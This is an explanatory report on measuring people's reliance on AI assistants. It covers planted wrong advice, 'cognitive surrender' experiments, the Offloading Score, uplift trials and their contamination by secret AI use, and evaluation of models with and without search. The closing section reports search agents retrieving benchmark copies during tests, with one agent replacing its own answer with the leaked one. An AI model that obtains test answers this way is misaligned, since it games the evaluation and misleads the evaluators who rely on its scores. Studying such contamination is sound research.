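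The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has taken this approach for its 2027 meeting. Authors may use AI, but they must submit a video in which at least one of them explains the paper. STOC introduced the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers describe the rule as an experiment.

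According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but not to generate the presentation itself. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

STOC listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee. Live interviews would take at least as long and would be harder to schedule. The organisers worried, among other things, that speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers. A video can't test this, because the author can rehearse it, perhaps from a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question.

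## Measuring how far a user relies on an assistant

A company that runs an AI assistant knows who used it and often has a copy of every message, but it may not know whether users check the answers or how much of their work they hand over. This differs from the problem facing an examiner who suspects hidden AI use, who first has to find out whether a student had help.

Researchers have tried to measure how far users rely on an assistant in two ways. Some give people wrong advice on purpose and count how many follow it, which measures overreliance. Others analyse a record of how people worked, which can measure reliance itself.

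### Planting wrong advice

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that 17 × 24 is 408, and she writes down 408. The answer is right, so nobody can tell whether she copied it or worked it out. If the chatbot had told her 418 and she had written 418, she would almost certainly have copied it. Researchers therefore make the assistant wrong on some questions without telling people which ones. The simplest measure is

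acceptance of wrong advice = wrong advice followed / wrong advice received

Some people would have made the same mistake without any advice, though, especially if it is a common one. Researchers can check this by asking for an answer first, then showing the advice and letting people change their minds. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which only covers questions where the person and the assistant disagreed at first:

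switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

In this invented example, a user answers 20 questions and the assistant is wrong on eight of them.

| Assistant's advice | User's first answer | Questions | Switched to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 | – |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 2 | – |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 |

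Her final answer matched the assistant's on five of the eight questions it got wrong, so her acceptance of wrong advice is 5/8, or 63%. She had already made the same mistake on two of those five, and she switched to the assistant's answer on the other three. Her first answer differed from the assistant's on 11 questions and she switched on seven of them, so her switch fraction is 7/11, or 64%.

The switch fraction doesn't separate good switches from bad ones. Four of her switches corrected a mistake and three replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the advice raised her score only from 13 to 14. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people take advice from AI, and nearly half used measures that make this distinction. On those measures, she switched on four of the five questions where only the assistant was right (80%), and kept her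 answer on three of the six where only she was right (50%). Someone who always copied the assistant would score 100% and 0%.

Studies can also use the same name for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis describe overreliance as accepting wrong advice, which would make her overreliance 63%. But the formula in their appendix counts only the right answers that the person changed to wrong ones and divides by all the disagreements, which would make it 3/11, or 27%.

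When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice is how far they move as a share of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a user guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, the assistant says 100,000, and she settles on 70,000, the weight is 30,000/60,000 = 0.5. A user who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, which would mean dividing by zero for anyone who ignored the advice.) Moving halfway towards a second opinion is often sensible, so a high weight is a sign of overreliance only if the advice was wrong.

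Both the switch fraction and the weight of advice require a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies collected one. But asking for a first answer can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Someone who has to commit to an answer has already done some thinking, whereas in everyday use many people ask a chatbot before they have thought about the question. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved how people rely on AI, and requiring a first answer is one way to do this. A study with this design may therefore find less overreliance than the same people would show at work.

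### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) avoided this problem by letting people ask the AI whenever they wanted. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered short reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

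The survey page had a built-in chatbot, GPT-4o, that people could use or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions chosen at random made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles that people got right in the first and third experiments. The columns for right and wrong AI include puzzles where people had the chatbot but didn't open it.

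| | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct AI raised accuracy by 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). People opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

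The 80% makes the advice look more harmful than it was, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to give anyway. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. When the chatbot's advice was faulty, people opened it on 53% of the puzzles. If the advice affected only those answers, it must have lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3/0.53). By that estimate, only about a third of the wrong answers people accepted from the chatbot replaced a right one.

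Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without AI, even though about half the advice was wrong. Those who happened to get more faulty advice weren't clearly less confident, so an evaluator can't find overreliance just by asking users how sure they are. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. A test that doesn't offer "I don't know" as an answer would miss this.

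Asking people how much they trust AI is somewhat more useful. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. But people who trust an assistant tend to follow its right answers too, so a high trust rating doesn't show that someone is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they were right. When they opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Everyone in the group received both the rewards and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.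 Outside an experiment, people rarely find out immediately when a chatbot has misled them.

The rewards look less effective if you compare people's accuracy with faulty AI to their accuracy alone. Faulty AI lowered accuracy by 12 points without rewards (from 42% to 31%) and by 19 points with them (from 64% to 46%). People with rewards rejected more wrong advice, but they were also better at solving the puzzles alone, so when they did follow it, they were more likely to be giving up a correct answer. The difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, since the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person. Still, there is no sign that rewards reduced the loss, though an evaluator who looked only at the rejection rate would think they had.

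### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the head, and argue that people who surrender let it replace the other two. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about it. Under Risko and Gilbert's broader definition, copying an answer without thinking counts as offloading too.

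The experiments recorded what people answered, which is only indirect evidence of how they thought. When people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73% of cases across the three experiments), and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (20%). In the remaining cases, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would be counted as surrendering. Someone who copied a right answer without reading the puzzle wouldn't appear in these figures, because they cover only cases where the chatbot was wrong.

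Surrender can also be reasonable, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Participants could not have known that this chatbot would be wrong half the time, and ordinary chatbots are usually far more reliable on short puzzles. If an assistant is wrong on 2% of questions, a user who accepts all its answers will get 2% wrong, while the people who worked alone in the first experiment got 54% wrong. The user would do worse by trusting her own judgement more, unless she could tell which answers to doubt.

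The 80% acceptance rate might not apply to such an assistant. People may check less when mistakes are rare, or they may gradually learn which kinds of question it gets wrong. A single session with seven puzzles is too short to show either effect. It also can't show how people behave when they could lose their job over a mistake, or when the task has no single right answer.

How often people accept wrong advice is also a poor measure of how much work they hand over. It doesn't distinguish a person who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes before opening the chatbot from one who opens it immediately, if both accept the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't train people with the chatbot and then test them without it, so their experiments give no evidence about skill loss.

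Planting errors in real work would answer some of these questions, but it could do serious damage. A developer might build on a planted bug for days before finding it, and few companies would want to harm their customers this way.

### Hint logs in tutoring software

If researchers have a record of how people worked, they can study that instead of planting anything. Developers of tutoring software have done this for more than twenty years, because their programs can log every hint a pupil requests. If two pupils both solve a problem correctly, the one who needed four hints probably knows less than the one who needed none. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009) used hint requests to help predict pupils' test scores. Baker and colleagues (2004) detected pupils who were "gaming" the software, for example by clicking quickly through the hints until the answer appeared.

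Hint logs are easy to interpret because the designer decides in advance what each hint gives away. If the third hint contains the answer, and a pupil opens all three within five seconds, she probably didn't try to use the first two.

A conversation with a general chatbot has no fixed sequence of hints. A developer can ask it to fix one line or to build the whole application, and either request takes one message, so counting requests does not measure how much work the developer handed over. Solo share does not measure this either, because it only records when people first asked for help. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how much work the person would otherwise have done.

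### The Offloading Score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use language models to make this estimate. Software first records the user's screen, keystrokes and mouse clicks. A model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as writing a function or reading the AI's plan. Another model, GPT-5.2, picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each one with the steps an average person would have needed to get the same result by hand. If *n* is the number of steps in the recording and *m* is the estimated number without AI, then

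offloading score = (*m* − *n*)/*m*

Suppose a developer takes six steps, four alone and two with AI. If the model estimates that the two AI steps would have taken six steps by hand, then *m* is 4 + 6 = 10 and the score is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4, meaning the AI saved her 40% of the steps.

The share of steps saved can differ from the share of work handed over. An AI step that replaces exactly one manual step adds nothing to the score. A developer who has AI write a program in ten small pieces, each replacing one manual step, would score 0 even though the AI wrote everything. The formula also gives every step the same weight, whether it is renaming a file or finding a difficult bug.

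Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. The one-hour group averaged 0.451 and the four-hour group averaged 0.308, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.018).

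The groups didn't differ significantly on the usual measures, which included the number of exchanges with the AI, the share of time spent using it, the share of code that came from it, and how demanding the developers found the work.

That isn't strong evidence that the new score is better. The share of code from AI was 15% in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.072). With only 20 people in each group, one measure can easily reach significance and another miss it by luck. A simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, also separated the groups (16% in the one-hour group and 10% in the four-hour group, *p* = 0.03). Researchers can calculate it from the list of steps and don't have to guess how people would have worked without AI.

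The guess has a large effect on the score. Developers in the two groups took almost the same number of steps with AI, 17 and 18 on average. To produce the group averages, GPT-5.2 must have replaced each AI step with roughly eight steps by hand in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. That difference accounts for most of the gap between the scores. The difference may be real, because developers in the one-hour group were in a hurry and may have asked for bigger pieces of work. They also reused the AI's output directly more often (26% of labelled interactions, compared with 12%). But if GPT-5.2 misjudged how many steps those pieces would have taken by hand, the scores are wrong too.

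The researchers checked the estimates in several ways. People rated more than 85% of a sample of the imagined steps as at least moderately plausible, and the steps resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of other tasks. But the formula uses only the number of steps, and a set of steps can pass both checks and still be twice as long as it should be. Scores also stayed similar when the researchers used a different model, although two models could make the same mistake.

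It's also uncertain how far time pressure increases reliance. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people with no time limit. Thirty seconds may be too short to type a question and read the reply, so the result is weak evidence about developers who have an hour.

### An average user and a real one

The Offloading Score compares each developer with an imaginary average person. If the developer in the example is an expert who would have needed only eight steps by hand, her score should be (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25. If she is a beginner who would have needed 20 steps, it should be 0.7. If she is a beginner who would never have finished without AI, no value of *m* is correct. The method gives her 0.4 in all three cases, as long as she works with AI in the same six steps.

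Padmakumar and colleagues simulated an average person because they had too little information to simulate each developer. That is reasonable for comparing groups of similar people. But an evaluator can't use the score to tell whether a particular user could have done the work alone, because the method assumes that the average person could.

The score is also a weak predictor of how well people understand what they have made. After finishing, the developers answered ten questions about how their program worked. Those with higher offloading scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, which is too small to distinguish from no relationship in a sample of 40 people.

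About 30% of the developers had moderate or high scores and still understood their code well. Without them, the correlation was −0.440. But removing people who don't fit a pattern always makes it look stronger, so the first correlation is the better guide to developers in general.

Some of these heavy users seem to have been learning from the AI. Five of the 11 whose survey answers the researchers describe had used it for features they didn't know how to build. One said in an interview that they had planned the work by going back and forth with the AI, to avoid limiting themselves to one line of thinking. The developer with the highest offloading score in this group, 0.65, still understood the code well enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

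Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance can be appropriate for people who use AI in this way. For the other developers, they propose treating scores above a certain level as overreliance, by which they mean reliance that leaves people with too little understanding of their work, whether or not the AI was wrong. To apply such a limit, an evaluator would first have to know which kind of user someone was, which can't be determined from the score.

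### What people write to the assistant

The wording of users' messages may help show whether they are learning or just want an answer. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with board games. In the main test, 111 people finished a game of Othello with an AI assistant, then two similar games alone. Othello players try to end up with more than half of the 64 discs on the board. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, so that bad advice wouldn't affect the results, and let it reveal that move if asked. Players had to send it at least five messages.

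A panel of three language models labelled each message by its purpose. A message counted as thinking aloud if the player explained some of their own reasoning, such as why a move looked risky. Asking what to play next counted as a solution request, known as executive help in research on help-seeking. The researchers then calculated what share of each player's messages had each label, and compared it with the player's final number of discs.

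| Share of messages | Correlation with discs, with AI | Correlation with discs, alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked for more solutions did better while they had the AI and worse once it was gone. Assisted and unassisted scores were negatively correlated (−0.31), so ranking these players by their assisted scores would have tended to place those who did worse without the AI higher.

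Individual players could differ widely. One opened with "Where?!" and then wrote "now?" four times. The conversation took 68 seconds, and the player narrowly won with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles, never requested a move, and described the assistant as not helpful. This player lost badly with the AI, with 19 discs, but averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

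All of these results are correlations, and people who explain their reasoning to a chatbot may study the board carefully anyway. To account for this, Li and colleagues adjusted for players' self-rated skill, the quality of their first move and their confidence in it, all measured before the AI was available. The link with thinking aloud remained. But those measures barely predicted results even among 100 people who played every game without AI, so adjusting for them did little to rule out that explanation.

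The comparison with those 100 people also gives no sign that the AI harmed learning on average. Once everyone was playing alone, people who had used the AI finished with 0.25 more discs per game than people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.8 more discs than the group without AI. They weren't assigned to think aloud, so this doesn't show that other players would improve by copying them.

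Li and colleagues tested one part of the explanation directly. They rewrote real messages as requests for the next move and sent them to four AI models, with the rest of the conversation unchanged. The models gave more direct answers to the rewritten messages. A player's wording can therefore change the AI's reply, but the researchers didn't test whether the different replies would change what the player learns.

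Messages can be hard to label. Some that were labelled as thinking aloud came close to asking for the answer, as when a player named a square and asked whether it was any good. The odds that the assistant would reply with the best move were almost seven times as high for these messages as for other thinking aloud. On a sample of 150 messages, the models' agreement with a human coder was 0.62 for thinking aloud and 0.94 for solution requests, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

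A company could still apply such labels to millions of conversations and see whether its users are asking for more finished answers than they did a year ago. Judging one user this way would be much less reliable. A correlation of 0.36 means that thinking aloud accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how players ranked when they played alone (0.36² = 0.13). Many players who rarely explained their reasoning must have done well without the AI, and the only way to identify them was to have them play without it.

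## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An uplift trial estimates how much access to AI improves people's results. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which may use the AI, or a control group, which may not, and give both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average results. The treatment group keeps the AI during the task, whereas in the removal design everyone takes the final test without it. An uplift trial therefore measures what people can do with the AI but not what they have learned.

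Governments and AI companies use these trials to judge whether a model could help people do something dangerous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an organiser's account of one such trial, run with a group called Active Site in summer 2025. The researchers gave 153 novices either AI models or only the internet, and had them spend eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. There were signs that the AI helped with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together. This surprised most experts, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

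Such a result is reassuring only if the control group really worked without AI. If novices in the internet group had secretly asked a chatbot for help, the trial would have missed some of the uplift. The more people rely on AI, the harder it is to get a proper control group, because some refuse to take part, some withhold the tasks they most want AI for, and some use it in secret.

### Secret use in the control group

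Suppose people average 50 points on a task alone and 70 with AI, so the true gain is 20. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group, the control group's average rises to 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 55. The treatment group still averages 70, so the measured gain is 15.

People in the treatment group may also leave the AI unused. If everyone who uses AI gains the same amount, then

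reported gain = true gain × (share of treatment group using AI − share of control group using AI)

If 80% of the treatment group and 25% of the control group use AI, a true gain of 20 points shrinks to a measured difference of 11. Smaller gains also take more participants to detect. A trial that has to detect 15 points instead of 20 needs about 78% more, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

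A quarter is realistic, since about that share of the control group in Shen and Tamkin's pilot still used AI after stricter warnings. Before those warnings the share was 35%, which would make a true gain of 20 points appear as 13.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Participants can also pass AI-generated material or advice to each other, so someone in the control group may benefit without using a chatbot.

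People in the control group may come across AI even if they follow the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in. A control group with "only the internet" may therefore be reading AI-written answers at the top of its search results. The trial then estimates how much a chatbot adds to a search engine that already includes some AI. This gain is smaller than the gain over no AI at all, though it may be the one a policymaker wants to know.

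Secret use also distorts human baselines, the scores evaluators collect from people to compare with a model's. METR's account mentions one such comparison, in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Suppose people average 60 on a test and a model scores 90. If a quarter of the people secretly pasted their questions into that model, the human average would rise to 67.5, and the model's lead would shrink from 30 points to 22.5. At Shen and Tamkin's rate of 35%, the lead would be 19.5 points.

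The error can be worse if the evaluator treats the top quarter of participants as the expert standard. When few people can score 90 alone, most of that top quarter may have copied from the model, so the evaluator would be comparing the model with itself.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR has also used trials to measure how AI affects experienced programmers' speed. In early 2025, it found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. It started a second trial with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues no longer consider its results reliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

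The second trial involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in their own open-source projects. Developers submitted a description of each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The developers then recorded how long each task took. The table shows how much AI changed the time per task, so a minus sign means developers were faster with AI.

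| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so the results alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR (2026) thinks they probably understate the speedup, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

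Random assignment can't correct for tasks that nobody submits. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would save her 10 minutes each on six tasks and 60 minutes each on the other four, an overall saving of 30%. If she submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Recruiting a thousand developers who choose their tasks the same way would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

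Developers can also skew the results by dropping tasks after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, work without AI looks faster than it is, and AI seems to save less time than it does. Some developers also worked on something else while waiting for an AI agent, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

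METR cut the pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which probably deterred some people. But METR thinks refusals and withheld tasks increased mainly because developers expected more from AI than before.

Those expectations could be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points on average, so AI may not save much time on the tasks that developers withhold because it seems indispensable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some evidence from the tasks that developers did submit, using predictions they made before learning whether they could use AI. AI cut the time by an estimated 12% on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. This fits METR's explanation, although TFD chose the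 one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

TFD also estimated how large the speedup might be with the missing developers and tasks included. The estimate rose from 6% across the whole sample to about 20%, but only if half of the developers were missing and they gained as much as the participant with the largest estimated speedup. TFD doesn't present this as a true correction, since nobody has data on the missing work. METR says that withholding and refusal seem to affect a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the error. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whom METR may most want to study.

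### Students who objected to the control group

*Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (Benedek and Sziklai, 2025) reports an experiment in an operations research course at Corvinus University of Budapest. In spring 2025, the researchers randomly divided the class into two groups. One group could use AI in class and in exams, while the other took its tests in a computer lab without internet access. Students had less choice than the developers in METR's study, who could decline to take part if they disliked the rules. The students could refuse to let the researchers use their data, but they still had to stay in their assigned group.

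To keep the grades fair, the researchers compared the groups' averages after each test and gave everyone in the lower-scoring group the difference in extra points. The university's ethics board and student council had approved the plan. Many students still thought it was unfair, because those with AI could get similar grades with less studying and spend the time they saved on other courses. Grades also affected who received stipends and free tuition.

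The protests grew over the semester. About a dozen students went to the media, and one appealed to Hungary's State Secretary for Higher Education, who wrote that the experiment might harm equal opportunities. A week before the exam period, the university merged the groups and allowed everyone to use AI in the final exam. The researchers had argued for banning AI for everyone instead, because some students could afford better tools than others. The university's legal department replied that the university needed to restore the perception of equity.

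| Test | AI group | Offline group | Who could use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First midterm, out of 18 | 12.6 | 10.9 | AI group |
| Second midterm, out of 18 | 11.5 | 5.9 | AI group |
| Paper test, out of 50 | 30.1 | 27.7 | Nobody |
| Final exam, out of 54 | 40.5 | 41.5 | Everyone |

The two midterms still work as an uplift trial, because only one group had AI. The gain was 1.7 points on the first and 5.6 on the second. The gain may have been larger on the second because the material was harder, but the offline students may also have become discouraged. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this risk as "resentful demoralization", in which people who know they are missing out on AI put in less effort, making AI look more useful than it is. Secret AI use by the offline group makes AI look less useful than it is, and both problems can occur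 in the same trial.

The merger most undermined the paper test, a set of true-or-false questions that everyone answered without AI. Benedek and Sziklai had predicted that the offline group would do better on it because those students had to learn the material. Instead, the AI group got 2.4 more questions right on average. The researchers suspect that the offline students stopped preparing once they knew they would have AI in the final exam. That is plausible, but no one can check it because the university had removed the difference between the groups before the test.

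Benedek and Sziklai still conclude that uncontrolled AI use reduced students' knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. The average score on the paper test was low, at 30 correct answers, when someone who guesses every answer should get about 25. A student who knows ten answers and guesses the other 40 should also get about 30. But the earlier classes took different exams, and this test was worth only 10 of the course's 100 points, so students may have decided that it wasn't worth studying for.

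### What the remedies cost

The 2026 guidelines contain 33 recommendations for running uplift trials, and the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested many of the same measures. According to the guidelines themselves, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials.

The most direct way to prevent secret AI use is to hand out restricted laptops, block AI websites on the network, and schedule the groups at different times so that they don't meet. This works best for a short task in a supervised room, which may not be much like real work. In a trial that lasts for weeks, participants can use a chatbot at home. Long trials are expensive even without constant supervision. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models during it. The organiser considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than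 money.

When blocking isn't possible, the guidelines recommend tracking what participants do through activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Participants have to consent to this, and screen recordings won't show what someone does on their phone. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay or facing any other penalty. An amnesty is easy to run, but it misses anyone who used AI and doesn't admit it.

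Researchers then have to decide what to do about the cheats they find. Some interviewees favoured removing them, but that undoes part of the random assignment. In the example with a true gain of 20 points, suppose the quarter of the control group who cheated would have averaged 38 without AI and the others 54. Removing the cheats leaves a control group that averages 54, so the measured gain is 16, hardly better than the 15 measured with the cheats included.

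The guidelines instead recommend an intention-to-treat analysis for the main result, which keeps everyone in their assigned group. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect for people who follow the rules. If everyone in the treatment group uses the AI, they divide the reported gain by the share of the control group that didn't cheat, which here gives 15/0.75 = 20 points. They need to know how many people cheated to do this. The result equals the true average only if cheaters and non-cheaters gain equally from AI. If cheaters would gain 35 points and everyone else 15, the true average is still 20, but the reported gain is 11.25 and the correction raises it only to 15.

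Paying people more might persuade them to work without AI, though this could be expensive. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, but it also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses for good results make participants' motivation more realistic but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

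METR could stop developers from withholding tasks by assigning the tasks itself, but the trial would be less realistic because developers wouldn't be working on their own projects. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

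Benedek and Sziklai suggest having the groups swap halfway through the semester, so that every student has AI for half of it. Students might still complain if one half was harder than the other. In hindsight, the researchers also think they should have let students opt out, for example by taking an oral exam, even though they expected few to do so. The guidelines suggest offering the control group AI after the study. That may make people more willing to wait, but it means researchers can no longer compare the later progress of students with and without AI.

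The guidelines also call for a stricter statistical threshold than most researchers use, a *p*-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. They advise planning trials to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A simple trial needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 at that threshold, and about 530 in each group if a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

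*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of aiming for statistical power. Such a description can show where a novice got stuck and what the AI told her. But with only a few participants, researchers can't tell whether she succeeded because of the AI or because she was unusually capable.

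Surveys don't need a control group because they ask people how much AI helps them. In METR's survey, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, or a 67% cut in time. That is far more than the 4% and 18% in METR's second trial, although the survey came later and covered different people. Part of the gap may come from the trial's selection problems, but people also tend to overestimate the time AI saves them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

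Researchers can also use natural experiments, in which some people get AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that companies often introduce new tools in stages anyway, so nobody has to give up a tool they already use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It found that the tools made coding more productive, but that output rose by less, partly because people needed longer to review the code that AI agents helped produce.

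Like the study of the Chinese county, this one assumes parallel trends, so its results would be wrong if firms adopted AI when their productivity was about to rise anyway. Programmers at firms that haven't adopted AI may be using it through their own accounts, so secret use can affect this design too. The method also needs firms that haven't yet adopted AI, which will be harder to find as adoption spreads.

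## Testing whether an AI model depends on outside help

An evaluator can usually switch off whatever help an AI model has during a test, whereas people in a control group can use AI in secret. The basic method is to run the same model on the same questions with and without an aid. The gap in scores measures how much the model depends on that aid. The model doesn't remember the first run during the second, so practice can't affect the comparison.

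Models being tested commonly have four kinds of aid. A search tool lets a model find and open web pages. Code execution lets it write a program and read the result, so it can multiply two nine-digit numbers exactly instead of working out the answer itself. The scaffold is the software that connects the model to these tools and limits how many steps it can take. The fourth aid is the model's own written working.

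The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has described scaffolds as a key factor in advancing what AI can do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A scaffold may, for example, summarise a model's earlier steps so that the model doesn't run out of room for new ones. An evaluator who switches off search and also changes the scaffold can't tell which change affected the score.

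The test also has to compare the same model with and without help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent that Alibaba made by further training a general model. On 149 questions from a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, the agent scored 24.8% with search and 15.4% without it, so search added about 9 points. The general model scored 12.8%. Comparing it with the agent using search would overstate the gain from search as 12 points, because about 3 of those points came from the extra training.

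### Why one comparison is not enough

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test three times, with these invented results:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Open web search | 60 |
| Search with answer-bearing sites blocked | 52 |
| No search | 30 |

Search raised the score by 30 points, 8 from the blocked pages and 22 from the rest of the web. An evaluator who ran only the first and last tests would attribute all 30 points to the model's research skills.

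The 8 and the 22 are estimates. The 8 is too high if a blocked site also holds ordinary useful pages, and too low if other sites have copies of the answers. The score of 30 may reflect answers the model saw in training as well as its reasoning.

The 30-point gain can also hide questions that the model got wrong only when it had search. The model might have got 28 questions right both times, 32 only with search and 2 only without it. A misleading page may have led it to the wrong answer on those two, or it may have got them right without search by luck, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Running each test several times helps to separate these explanations.

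### Finding the answers during the test

Search-time contamination occurs when a model finds a test's questions or answers online while taking the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured it in three search agents from Perplexity. They tested the agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions written by experts; SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

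This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of attempts at GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and submitted the one it found.

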